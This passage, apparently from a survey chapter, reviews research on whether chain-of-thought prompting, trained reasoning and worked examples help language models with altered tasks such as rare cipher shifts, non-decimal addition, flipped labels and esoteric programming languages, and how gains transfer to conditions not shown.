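Final scores alone can't separate recall from slips. That takes a task with steps that are easy to check and versions that differ in how common they are. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and decoding it means moving each letter back three places.

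Internet forums hide spoilers and puzzle solutions by shifting each letter 13 places, which makes 13 by far the most common shift in web text. It is also the hardest shift to decode by counting, because the alphabet has 26 letters and the original letter is 13 places away in either direction. Decoding a shift of 25 takes only one step forward. The most familiar version of this task therefore takes the most work, whereas familiar versions of a task are usually easier.

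Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, three leading models of 2023 and 2024, on seven-letter strings at all 25 shifts. The strings ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each one was. Every prompt included one solved example, so the step-by-step version was one-shot chain-of-thought, a stronger aid than the bare phrase Wu and colleagues used.

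GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts of the cipher without written steps, and averaged 32% with letter-by-letter steps. It was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires. Writing out the steps helped it apply that arithmetic to letters, but only some of the time.

Prabhakar and colleagues found three influences on the step-by-step scores, all with strong statistical support:

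- Accuracy fell as the number of moves per letter grew, the pattern one expects if each move has some chance of going wrong.
- Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, although that shift needs the most moves, which points to memorisation.
- Accuracy was much higher when the right answer was a likely word. At a shift of 13, it was 70% for the most probable strings and 26% for the least probable.

The errors at large shifts were partly systematic. For shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved each letter a distance that would have been right in the opposite direction, as if it had mixed up going back 20 places with going forward 6.

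They also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought with its final answers. Each row of the table below covers 100 strings. "Steps right" means that the letters in the chain, when joined, spell the correct word.

| Shift | Type of answer | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common word | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
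| 4 | Nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Common word | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | Nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For common words at a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers but wrote only 16 correct chains. In 55 cases, it wrote a wrong chain and then gave the right word. If the steps spell STAZ, a model that favours likely words may answer STAY. This corrects an error if the word is STAY but introduces one if the word is STAZ. With nonsense strings at a shift of 4, neither likelihood nor memory could help, and GPT-4 reached the right answer after only one of its 79 faulty chains.

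GPT-4 wrote correct chains for 47 of 200 strings at the rare shift of 4 and for 32 of 200 at the common shift of 13. The difference is small enough to be partly chance, but the chains were certainly no better at the common shift. Yet the final answers were right for 96 strings at the common shift and 61 at the rare one. The common shift's advantage therefore arose after the written steps, when the model produced its answer. A prompt that improves the steps won't remove that kind of advantage unless it also makes the model rely on them.

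GPT-4 needed to write out the intermediate letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same procedure but print an asterisk in place of each letter, accuracy fell back to about the level of the plain prompt. It was no better when the instructions told the model to think of each letter without writing it. Errors in the example's working hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, so the demonstration did not need to be correct.

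### Policy findings that run against expectation

The results so far come from models of 2023 and 2024. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests newer models on a different kind of conflict between habit and the right answer. Its benchmark has 40 published findings on the effects of policies. Some match common expectations, such as the finding that a Californian tobacco-control programme reduced smoking. Others contradict them. For example, when daycare centres in Israel began fining parents for late pick-ups, more parents came late, apparently because the fine turned a moral duty into a service they could pay for.

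These are not strictly altered tasks, because every finding is about the real world and the prompt doesn't change any rules. He also chose studies prominent enough to be in the training data. But if writing out its reasoning helps a model resist a familiar answer, it should help at least as much with the daycare fines as with the tobacco programme.

He tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, all released in 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. Fourteen cases had yes-or-no answers, and accuracy on them was 98.7%, too high to show much about the prompts. For the other 26, the model had to say whether the outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The table gives accuracy on those directional cases.

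| Prompt | All 26 cases | 8 counter-intuitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "Experienced econometrician" persona | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Structured template for the reasoning | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Claim that some analysts see no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Step-by-step prompting added 26.7 points on obvious cases and 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones, widening the gap between them by 12.9 points. The size of the gap can be roughly estimated from the published averages. Accuracy on obvious cases must have been between 69% and 74% with the plain question and at least 96% with step-by-step prompting, so the gap grew from close to zero to between 12 and 17 points.

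He concludes that written reasoning only partly overcomes a model's first intuition. In his regression on all 40 cases, the benefit of reasoning in steps has an odds ratio of 17.3 for obvious cases and about 4.8 for counter-intuitive ones. Some of that difference may come from the yes-or-no questions, which make up 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases and none of the obvious ones. Accuracy on these questions was near 100%, so no prompt could improve it much. Among the directional cases, the benefit in percentage points is still larger for obvious cases, but only eight directional cases are counter-intuitive. Two of those eight, on daycare fines and laws on carrying concealed handguns, had accuracies of 39% and 38% across all models and prompts, while the other six averaged about 79%.

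The labels are another weak point. He classified the cases himself, and three people who predicted the outcomes agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). He acknowledges that what surprises a layperson may be obvious to a specialist, and that researchers still dispute some of the findings.

With the plain question, models missed more than a quarter of the obvious cases, which they should not do if they know the literature. The wording may be partly responsible. "What would have happened" without the policy can mean a comparison with what did happen or with the years before. If a model compares with the years before, "no significant change" is often a sensible reply, but it was never the correct answer to a directional question. The step-by-step prompt asked for "the most likely counterfactual direction", which steers a model towards an increase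 or a decrease. Some of the gain on both kinds of case may therefore come from a clearer question rather than from the reasoning.

Taking a majority vote over ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive directional cases only from 69% to 71.9%, so the models mostly repeated the same wrong answers. Their accuracy on a study was also unrelated to its fame, as measured by citations.

The pooled results hide large differences between models. Averaged over all five prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% on the counter-intuitive directional cases and 94.3% on all directional cases, while GPT-4.1 scored 43.2% and 51.7%. The two Claude models did slightly better on the counter-intuitive cases than on the full set. Because GPT-5.2 scored so high even with a misleading prompt among the five, asking it for steps probably helps much less than the pooled gain of 21 points suggests. The study used the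 models' default settings and did not vary how long they reasoned before answering, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2's consistency comes from trained reasoning or from better knowledge of the findings.

### Reasoning by training

To find out whether trained reasoning narrows the gap, one would test the same model on the familiar and altered versions of a task, both before and after the training or with reasoning switched off and on. Comparing prompts can't replace this, since a reasoning model may write out steps whether or not the prompt asks for them. Each of the available studies does only part of this test.

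McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, returned to shift ciphers with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a hidden chain of thought. The researchers compared it with five earlier models on common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, the models formed acronyms from the first letter of each word or from the second, and sorted words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

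All five earlier models did far better on the common version of at least some tasks, but o1-preview scored about the same on both versions of every task. With acronyms, it got 100% and 99.9%. On this evidence alone, trained reasoning had closed the gap, but the scores were so high that they might not have shown a difference in skill.

McCoy and colleagues then made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview had to compare later letters, and it sorted clearly better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it decoded likely messages equally well at the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12, but it decoded less likely messages more accurately at 13. Overall, its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

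The length of the model's reasoning is a second measure of difficulty. OpenAI did not show users the chain of thought but did report its length. For ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even where accuracy was nearly equal. On the other three tasks, the lengths were almost the same. A model can therefore score equally on both versions but need more tokens for the rare one, which would matter if the harness limited the length of the reasoning.

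McCoy and colleagues offer two possible causes. The model may favour probable text while it writes the chain, as GPT-4 did, or it may prefer chains that end in a plausible answer. They could not examine either because the chains were hidden. The models they compared also differ in much more than reasoning, so we can't attribute all of the improvement over the earlier five to the training. Still, the gap shrank below what the original tests could detect, which refutes any claim that a gap of this type must persist at full size.

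Researchers can train small open models themselves, so studies of these models can test the training more directly. The models in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* had been rewarded for correct final answers to ordinary maths problems, and they lost 28 and 34 points when problems contained a false premise. One altered problem changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2+3×4 is 20, not 14. A model given this problem wrote out its reasoning but used the ordinary order throughout.

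Faulty questions can explain only a little of the drop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems, and three doctoral students who checked 50 of them judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. However, the scoring was strict, and an answer counted only if the model used the false premise and nothing that contradicted it.

A more important limitation is that the experiment reports altered scores only for the models after reinforcement learning. On the standard maths benchmark, the training raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.6% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 74.0% for the larger one. A large gap remained after training, but without the earlier altered scores, we can't tell whether it had narrowed or widened. There is reason to expect limited benefits, because ordinary problems contain no altered rules, so a reward for solving them never penalises a model for ignoring one.

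Wang and Liu's football-database test uses newer models and matched questions. GPT-5.4-Mini's gap grew as the questions became harder, but the other models didn't show the same pattern. The table gives the gap in points for the six models with the highest overall accuracy on the true facts.

| Model | One table | Several tables | Several tables, with filtering or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | −1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
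| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4.9 | 31.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 43.0 | 9.5 |

Of the ten models in the study, only GPT-5.4-Mini had a gap that grew at both steps. For the other five in the table, the gap was widest on questions that only required combining tables. Wang and Liu attribute such reversals to weak models whose scores on the true facts were already low. That may be right for the Llama model, which got 40.5% of the hardest questions right with the true facts, but not for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which got 94.6%. The 8.8-point rise from 10.1 to 18.9 is uncertain because, with 79 and 74 questions at the two levels, its standard error is about 9 points if the answers are treated as independent.

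In two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, the larger model had the smaller overall gap. Qwen3.5's gap was 17.8 points in the two-billion-parameter version and 11.7 in the nine-billion-parameter version, although the larger model also had higher accuracy on the true facts. Gemma 4's gap was about 17 points in the smaller version and 12 in the larger. In Meta's Llama 3.2, the larger model had the larger gap, with 10.3 points for the three-billion-parameter version and 6.1 for the one-billion-parameter version, though the smaller model got only 26.6% right with the true facts. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the smallest gap among the strong models, at 3.7 points. Capable small models of 2026 have much smaller gaps on this kind of task than GPT-4 had on most of the 2023 suite, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

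These figures provide little evidence about reasoning, because the prompt required the model to use only the tables and to give a short answer before a brief explanation. Text that comes after the answer can't help to produce it. Wang and Liu do not report whether any of the models reasoned in a hidden chain first. Their matched questions would be well suited to the missing experiment, which would compare the same model with its reasoning on and off, on the true and the false tables, with any visible working placed before the answer.

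## Worked examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues left open whether worked examples teach a language model a new task or help it recognise a familiar one. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task learning and task recognition. If examples only help the model recognise tasks, they can't help much with base-9 addition unless the model learned it during training.

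One theory that Pan and colleagues discuss treats the examples purely as evidence about which task the user wants. If $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\tau$ runs over the tasks that the model learned in training, then

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, \tau).$$

The demonstrations $D$ affect only $P(\tau \mid D)$, the probability that $\tau$ is the intended task. Training has already fixed $P(y \mid x, \tau)$, which describes how well the model performs each task.

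The demonstration 34+28=63 is evidence for base 9, since the decimal answer is 62. A sum without a carry, such as 21+13=34, is correct in both bases and so favours neither. Suppose that decimal addition starts out 1,000 times as probable as base-9 addition, and that each demonstration with a carry is only ten times as probable in base 9, because prompts can contain mistakes. After three such demonstrations the two tasks are equally probable, and after six, base 9 is 1,000 times as probable. On this theory, accuracy rises until the task is clear and then stays at the level the model reached in training. If the model also learns how to do the task from the examples, accuracy can keep rising.

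### Random, flipped and invented labels

The two effects are easy to separate in classification because researchers can change only the labels in the demonstrations. In sentiment analysis, for example, the inputs are reviews and the labels are "positive" and "negative".

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels on the examples in the prompt with random ones. They tested six models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Correctly labelled examples generally beat no examples by a wide margin, but random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Even examples with labels that were always wrong usually beat no examples. With GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, always-wrong labels kept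 97% of the benefit in multiple choice but lowered classification scores by nearly 10 points.

Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label from the input lost 5 to 16 points. The examples seem to have helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

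This is good evidence for task recognition, but all the tasks were in their usual form. A model that can already tell a good review from a bad one doesn't need correct labels in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the model would learn from them if it needed to.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative one "positive", and swapped the labels in other two-label tasks too. Only the examples conveyed this altered rule. The researchers still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

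With 16 examples per label, text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave the true label 90.3% of the time when the examples had ordinary labels and 22.5% of the time when their labels were flipped. Because there were only two labels, its accuracy by the flipped rule was 77.5%. The gap between the ordinary and flipped tasks was therefore about 13 points when each had its own examples. With flipped examples, the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which means the examples weakened their tendency to give the true labels but did not get them to follow the flipped rule.

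Training to follow instructions had mixed effects. When the example labels were flipped, the answers of Google's PaLM matched the original labels as little as 31% of the time, which means they matched the flipped labels 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction training, never scored clearly below chance on the original labels, so it never clearly favored the flipped ones. However, when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction training strengthens both the use of existing associations and the learning of new ones, but strengthens the former more. If this holds generally, it would make altered tasks harder, because the model has to give up a familiar answer. But the effect isn't inevitable, since text-davinci-002 had also received instruction training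 and still followed most of the flipped examples.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) measures accuracy directly against the flipped rule, using as many examples as the experiment allowed for each model and averaging over 100 runs. Models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. This fits the results for text-davinci-002. Examples can override a model's strong tendency on most items and still leave the altered task harder than the ordinary one.

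Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of labels on 16 datasets, using models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Correct labels allow both recognition and learning. Random labels allow only recognition, because the pairs contain no information:

$$P(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = P(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

To isolate learning, the researchers removed the task description and gave each class an abstract label (a number, letter or symbol), reassigned for every prompt. The model then had to work out from the example pairs that, say, 1 meant a negative review.

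With random labels, accuracy stayed nearly flat as models grew and as examples increased. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large models improved steadily. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models scored as well as they did with correct labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

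So large models can do more than recognise a task. But a model that learns "1 means negative" has only learned a new name for a category it already knew, which is much less than learning to carry in base 9. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be linking the new patterns to concepts from training, which they say could be called an advanced form of task recognition.

The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both during a model's initial training and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse few-shot performance. They also combined two small models, adapting the combination to the two abilities, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters. A few-shot score depends on both abilities, so a poor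 score doesn't show which one is weak.

### GPT-4 with up to 16 examples

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two-digit addition with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt, each in the same number base as the test and with its working shown. The percentages below are GPT-4's accuracy.

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
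| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

With 16 examples, the gap vanished in base 8. It shrank from 59.6 to 11.5 points in base 9, from 41.7 to 13.0 in base 11 and from 24.2 to 11.2 in base 16. Nearly all of the improvement came from better answers in the altered bases, because the decimal score could hardly rise. The phrase "Let's think step by step" had narrowed the base-9 gap by 17 points, and the examples narrowed it by another 48. If each column of a sum counts as one step, GPT-4's accuracy per step in base 9 rose from about 62% to 94%.

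A single example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. One two-digit sum shows only two of the 36 possible pairs of digits, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The example seems to have helped the model recognize which procedure to use, though it may simply have shown a reliable way to set out the work.

In base 9, accuracy rose more gradually, which suggests that GPT-4 was learning something from the examples or that they were slowly overcoming its tendency to add in decimal. Sixteen example sums contain at most 32 different pairs of digits, less than a quarter of the 136 possible pairs in base 16, but GPT-4 got 88.7% of the base-16 sums right, so it wasn't just copying column results from the prompt. It either extended the carrying rule to new digits or drew on knowledge from training, and these scores don't show which.

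#### The harm from a single example

One example lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 56.5% to 25.7% in base 11 and from 74.0% to 49.1% in base 16. The base 11 result was worse than the 38.4% GPT-4 scored with the plain prompt, and the gap was 74 points instead of 61.6. An evaluator who tested only one example would conclude that examples lower accuracy.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the letters used as digits in bases above 10. Base 11 writes ten as A, and base 16 uses A to F. A single example may contain none of these letters, or it may show one without making clear when to use it. In base 11, 25+15 is 3A because the right-hand column adds up to ten, while 25+18 is 42 because the right-hand column adds up to thirteen, which is one eleven plus two. A model that has seen only the second sum has no example of a column that produces a letter.

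The example may also have replaced a method that was working reasonably well. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) observed in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* that without examples, models tend to convert to decimal and back. An example worked column by column steers the model away from conversion before it can add reliably by column in the new base. But this should also have caused a drop in base 9, where one example helped, so the letter digits are the better explanation for now. Comparing single examples with and without letter digits would be a simple test.

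GPT-4 needed four examples to recover and do better in base 11 than it had with none, but four were not enough in base 16.

#### Did the gains level off?

Wu and colleagues wrote that the improvement plateaus towards 16 examples and that adding more is unlikely to eliminate the gap, at least in arithmetic. The gains did shrink in percentage points, but they have to as accuracy approaches 100%. The share of remaining errors that disappeared with each doubling of the number of examples is therefore a more informative measure.

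| Number of examples | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 36% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 to 4 | 38% | 44% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| 8 to 16 | 18% | 36% | 32% |

In base 11, going from 8 to 16 examples removed 36% of the errors, about the same share as the previous doubling. From two examples onwards, the base-11 error rate roughly follows a power law,

$$1 - A(n) \approx 0.91\, n^{-0.70},$$

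where $n$ is the number of examples. If that continued, GPT-4 would have made about 5% errors with 64 examples. Four data points are a thin basis for such a projection, but they show no sign of a plateau.

The base 9 results support the claim better. The last doubling removed only 18% of the errors, a gain of 2.6 points. If each score is based on 1,000 sums and the answers are independent, the standard error of that gain is about 1.5 points, so the true gain could be zero. In base 11 the gain was 7.3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Accuracy may have been levelling off in base 9, but in bases 11 and 16 more examples were still helping when the experiment stopped.

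### Answers, working or explicit rules

Examples that show only answers can leave the rule ambiguous. The demonstrations 34+28=63 and 14+15=30 fit base-9 addition, but they also fit the rule "add in decimal, then add one". This shortcut works whenever only the right-hand column overflows, as in 25+18=44. For 57+68, where both columns overflow, it gives 126 instead of 136. A model given such examples could therefore get many answers right without learning to carry. Adding the working, such as "twelve is one nine and three", rules out the shortcut.

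Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, compared three prompt formats for addition on GPT-3.5, using five examples with numbers of up to five digits. One format showed only the answers, and another showed a scratchpad with the addition worked out digit by digit. The third, the rule-following format, included a short program for column addition, and each example quoted the relevant line of the program before applying it and recording the new values.

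In base 10, the rule-following examples did worse than examples with only answers. In base 9, accuracy held up well with the rule-following examples but fell sharply with the other two formats. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned shortcuts for base 10 addition, so detailed rules interfered, whereas it had little to rely on in base 9. The gap between the two bases therefore narrowed partly because the base 10 score was lower, as with word order and ukulele chords.

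Even when examples show the working, a model may use them more narrowly than the evaluator intended. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on three-digit base-9 sums that it rarely solved without examples. For each sum, they gave it ten worked examples, five chosen at random and five that differed from the test sum by only one digit. They then removed examples in every possible combination within each group and measured how accuracy changed.

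Hu and colleagues reported results for 14 sums where the full set of examples had improved accuracy by more than 80%. The similar examples contributed more than the random ones in all 14. The researchers conclude that the model was finding shortcuts in similar cases rather than extracting a general rule.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Changing one digit in a three-digit sum leaves two of its three columns untouched, so a similar example shows the model how to add those columns. A model that could carry correctly but made mistakes in single-digit base-9 sums, such as 5+8=14, would also benefit more from similar examples. A better test would rearrange the columns. The sum 725+816 contains the same pairs of digits as 257+168 in a different order. If this example helped as much as one that differed by a single digit, the model would be using the column results and not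 just the resemblance between the sums.

### A rule library that the model writes itself

Zhu and colleagues examined the mistakes GPT-4 made in base 16 when its prompt included five worked examples. They attributed 81% of the mistakes to incorrect rules, meaning false statements about what two digits add up to. To reduce these errors, they had the model collect its own correct rules before the test.

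The model first solves many practice sums with known answers, stating each rule as it uses it. In base 9, one such rule might be "5+8=14". Software counts how often each rule appears and how often the final answer is right when it does:

$$\text{confidence}(r) = \frac{\text{correctly solved sums that use } r}{\text{all sums that use } r}$$

Suppose the model writes "5+8=14" in 40 sums and solves 30 of them, but writes the decimal "5+8=13" in 12 sums and solves none. The first rule has a confidence of 75% and the second has zero. A correct rule can have a confidence below 100% because the model may make a mistake elsewhere in the same sum. Rules that occur often enough and have high enough confidence go into a library, which is included in the prompt for the test sums. The examples in that prompt show the model how to look up a rule when it needs one.

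The practice set contained 900 two-digit sums. Nobody had to write rules by hand, and the libraries ended up with more than 85% of the rules a perfect learner would have found. On test sums of two to four digits in bases 9, 11 and 16, GPT-4 averaged 25.6% with no examples, 57.4% with five worked examples and 78.4% with the library added. In base 10 with five examples, it scored 99.1%. If the library made no difference in base 10, it halved the gap between base 10 and the other bases, from about 42 points to 21.

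The rules had to be correct to help. When Zhu and colleagues kept the rules but replaced their results with random ones, GPT-4's average fell to 23.7%, slightly below its score with no examples. In experiments by Min and colleagues, random labels had done almost no harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between simple classification and multi-step reasoning. Familiarity is another likely reason, since a model can do a familiar task despite wrong labels but has less knowledge of base 11 to rely on.

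The library drew on 900 solved sums, which gave it a large advantage over the five-example prompt. Wu and colleagues' scores with 16 examples roughly indicate how much of the benefit could come from showing more examples alone. All figures in the table are for GPT-4 on two-digit sums.

| Prompt | Study | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no examples | Wu and colleagues | 38.6% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
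| 16 worked examples | Wu and colleagues | 88.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Step by step, no examples | Zhu and colleagues | 30.6% | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| 5 worked examples | Zhu and colleagues | 75.0% | 52.8% | 83.3% |
| 5 worked examples and library | Zhu and colleagues | 86.1% | 88.9% | 100.0% |

Sixteen ordinary examples did about as well as the library in bases 9 and 11. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts. Without examples, their base-11 scores differ by 34 points. Judging by their percentages, Zhu and colleagues also appear to have tested only 36 two-digit sums per base, so scores near 87% have standard errors of five or six points. The library may help more with longer sums. It raised accuracy on three-digit sums in base 9 from 36.8% to 68.4%, but it made no difference on four-digit sums in base 11.

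GPT-3.5 benefited much less. Its average rose from 20.8% with five examples to 24.1% with its own library and 23.7% with the better library from GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues report that it tended to use its own, mostly decimal, rules even when the prompt contained the correct ones. When they broke the problem into smaller questions and gave the lookup a separate prompt, GPT-4's library raised GPT-3.5's average from 20.5% to 32.2%, so part of the difficulty was finding the right rule among many.

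GPT-3.5 made good use of GPT-4's rules on a different task, working out which operation turns one list of numbers into another (for example, repeating each number as many times as its tens digit). It fully solved 15.2% of these problems with worked examples and 34.4% with GPT-4's rules. In base-9 addition, the model can always fall back on the familiar decimal answer, but the list problems have no such alternative. Each list problem also needs only one rule, so the model doesn't have to look up the right one. Both differences probably helped, but the arithmetic results show that a model won't necessarily use a correct rule in its prompt.

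### Unfamiliar programming languages

Writing code in an unfamiliar programming language is a more practical kind of altered task. The problems are the same as in Python, but the commands differ, and a model that writes good Python may have seen very little code that uses them. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tests models on four such languages, including Minipy and Pyth. With documentation and a few examples, the models could write some correct programs, but they did far worse than similar models do in common languages.

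The researchers then had models write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Adding solutions by the model DeepSeek raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% on the EsoEval benchmark. In Minipy, accuracy on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, rose from 51% to 65%. Both gains are about 14 percentage points, but the method removed 17% of the errors in Pyth and 29% in Minipy.

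The study attributes such gains to a few well-chosen examples that resemble the problem at hand. In Pyth, the added solutions came from the same benchmark as the test problems, which probably made close matches easier to find. The gain may therefore be smaller for programs unrelated to the benchmark. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that similarity matters, since similar examples helped far more than random ones.

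These examples also showed which commands to combine and how, while the documentation described each command. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), another test of programming in unusual languages, includes documentation even in its zero-shot prompt, so any benefit from examples there is in addition to what the documentation provides.

Like Zhu and colleagues' library, the added Pyth solutions were written by a model and selected by an outside check. DeepSeek could already solve those problems in Pyth, so its initial failures on other problems were not due to complete ignorance of the language. But the check also added information, because a person or an answer key identified the correct solutions. Without that, the same procedure would have put the model's mistakes into the prompt, and GPT-4's score with random rules shows how much false rules can hurt performance.

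## Whether gains carry over to conditions not shown

With 16 worked examples in base 9, GPT-4 solved 88.4% of new two-digit sums in that base. It may have picked up a general way of carrying, or only something useful for short base-9 sums. To find out, one can keep the examples and change the test. The test can differ from the examples in three ways:

- New items under the same rule, such as two-digit base-9 sums that are not among the examples.
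- Larger items under the same rule, such as six-digit base-9 sums.
- A new altered rule, such as two-digit sums in base 11.

Almost every gain from examples described so far was on new items, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

### The transfer ratio

Let $s$ be the condition that the examples show, $u$ a condition they don't show, $p_s$ the prompt with examples from $s$, and $p_0$ the same prompt without examples. The transfer ratio is the gain in the unshown condition divided by the gain in the shown one:

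$$T = \frac{A_u(p_s) - A_u(p_0)}{A_s(p_s) - A_s(p_0)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the examples help equally in both conditions, and a ratio of 0 means they help only in the condition they show. A negative ratio means they reduce performance in the other condition.

To measure transfer between bases, one gives the model base-9 examples, tests it in base 11, and compares the result with its score after base-11 examples. The comparison matters because the two bases leave different room for improvement. Sixteen examples in the matching base raised GPT-4's accuracy by 49.8 points in base 9 but by only 30.4 points in base 11, where it started higher. Suppose that 16 base-9 examples had raised its base-11 score by 15.2 points. The transfer ratio would be 0.31, which looks poor, yet the examples would have given half the benefit of examples in the right base. A second ratio makes this visible:

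$$T' = \frac{A_u(p_s) - A_u(p_0)}{A_u(p_u) - A_u(p_0)}$$

Both ratios become unreliable when the gain in the denominator is small.

The design also needs a control with decimal examples in the same layout. If these help as much in base 11 as the base-9 examples do, the model has learned only how to set out sums, not how to work in altered bases. Wrong answers can also show which base the model used. The sum 25+18 is 42 in base 11, 43 in decimal and 44 in base 9, so a model that answers 44 to the base-11 problem has applied the rule from the examples instead of the general method. If examples only help a model recognise the intended task, base-9 examples should help little in base 11 and may hurt, because they suggest the wrong base. Sums that involve the digit A need a separate score, since base-9 examples never show it.

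Expected accuracy should be lower on larger items, because a longer sum has more columns to get wrong. After 16 examples, GPT-4 got an estimated 94% of columns right in base 9, and at that rate it would solve 61% of eight-digit sums. A score near 61% would therefore mean the method had carried over fully, despite the 27-point drop in accuracy.

### New sums that need new steps

Some new items are much closer to the training examples than others. Hu and colleagues used about 10,000 base-9 sums to train and test GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. When they held back a random 30% for testing, the model got all of them right. They then held back only a block of 441 neighbouring sums, in which both numbers were close to 50. The model failed on sums in the middle of the block, although it had trained on more than 95% of the data. It did well near the edges, where the training set still included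 similar sums.

Writing out the steps changed which problems the model got wrong. In decimal addition with the working shown, the model could solve 42+43 inside a block of sums left out of training, but not 47+48. The second sum needs 4+4+1 in the tens column, and no training sum contained that step. The model could recombine steps it had seen but could not supply a missing one. Larger models, including GPT-3.5, had similar failures when Hu and colleagues trained them.

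A random test set would have hidden all this, and the same is true when the examples are in a prompt. A better test would leave some digit pairs out of the examples entirely and separately score the sums that need them.

### Stacking blocks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) studied larger problems and prompts of varying generality in Blocksworld, a standard planning task in which an agent moves one block at a time to build a required arrangement. The rules are not altered, but problems of any size are easy to generate and a program can check every plan.

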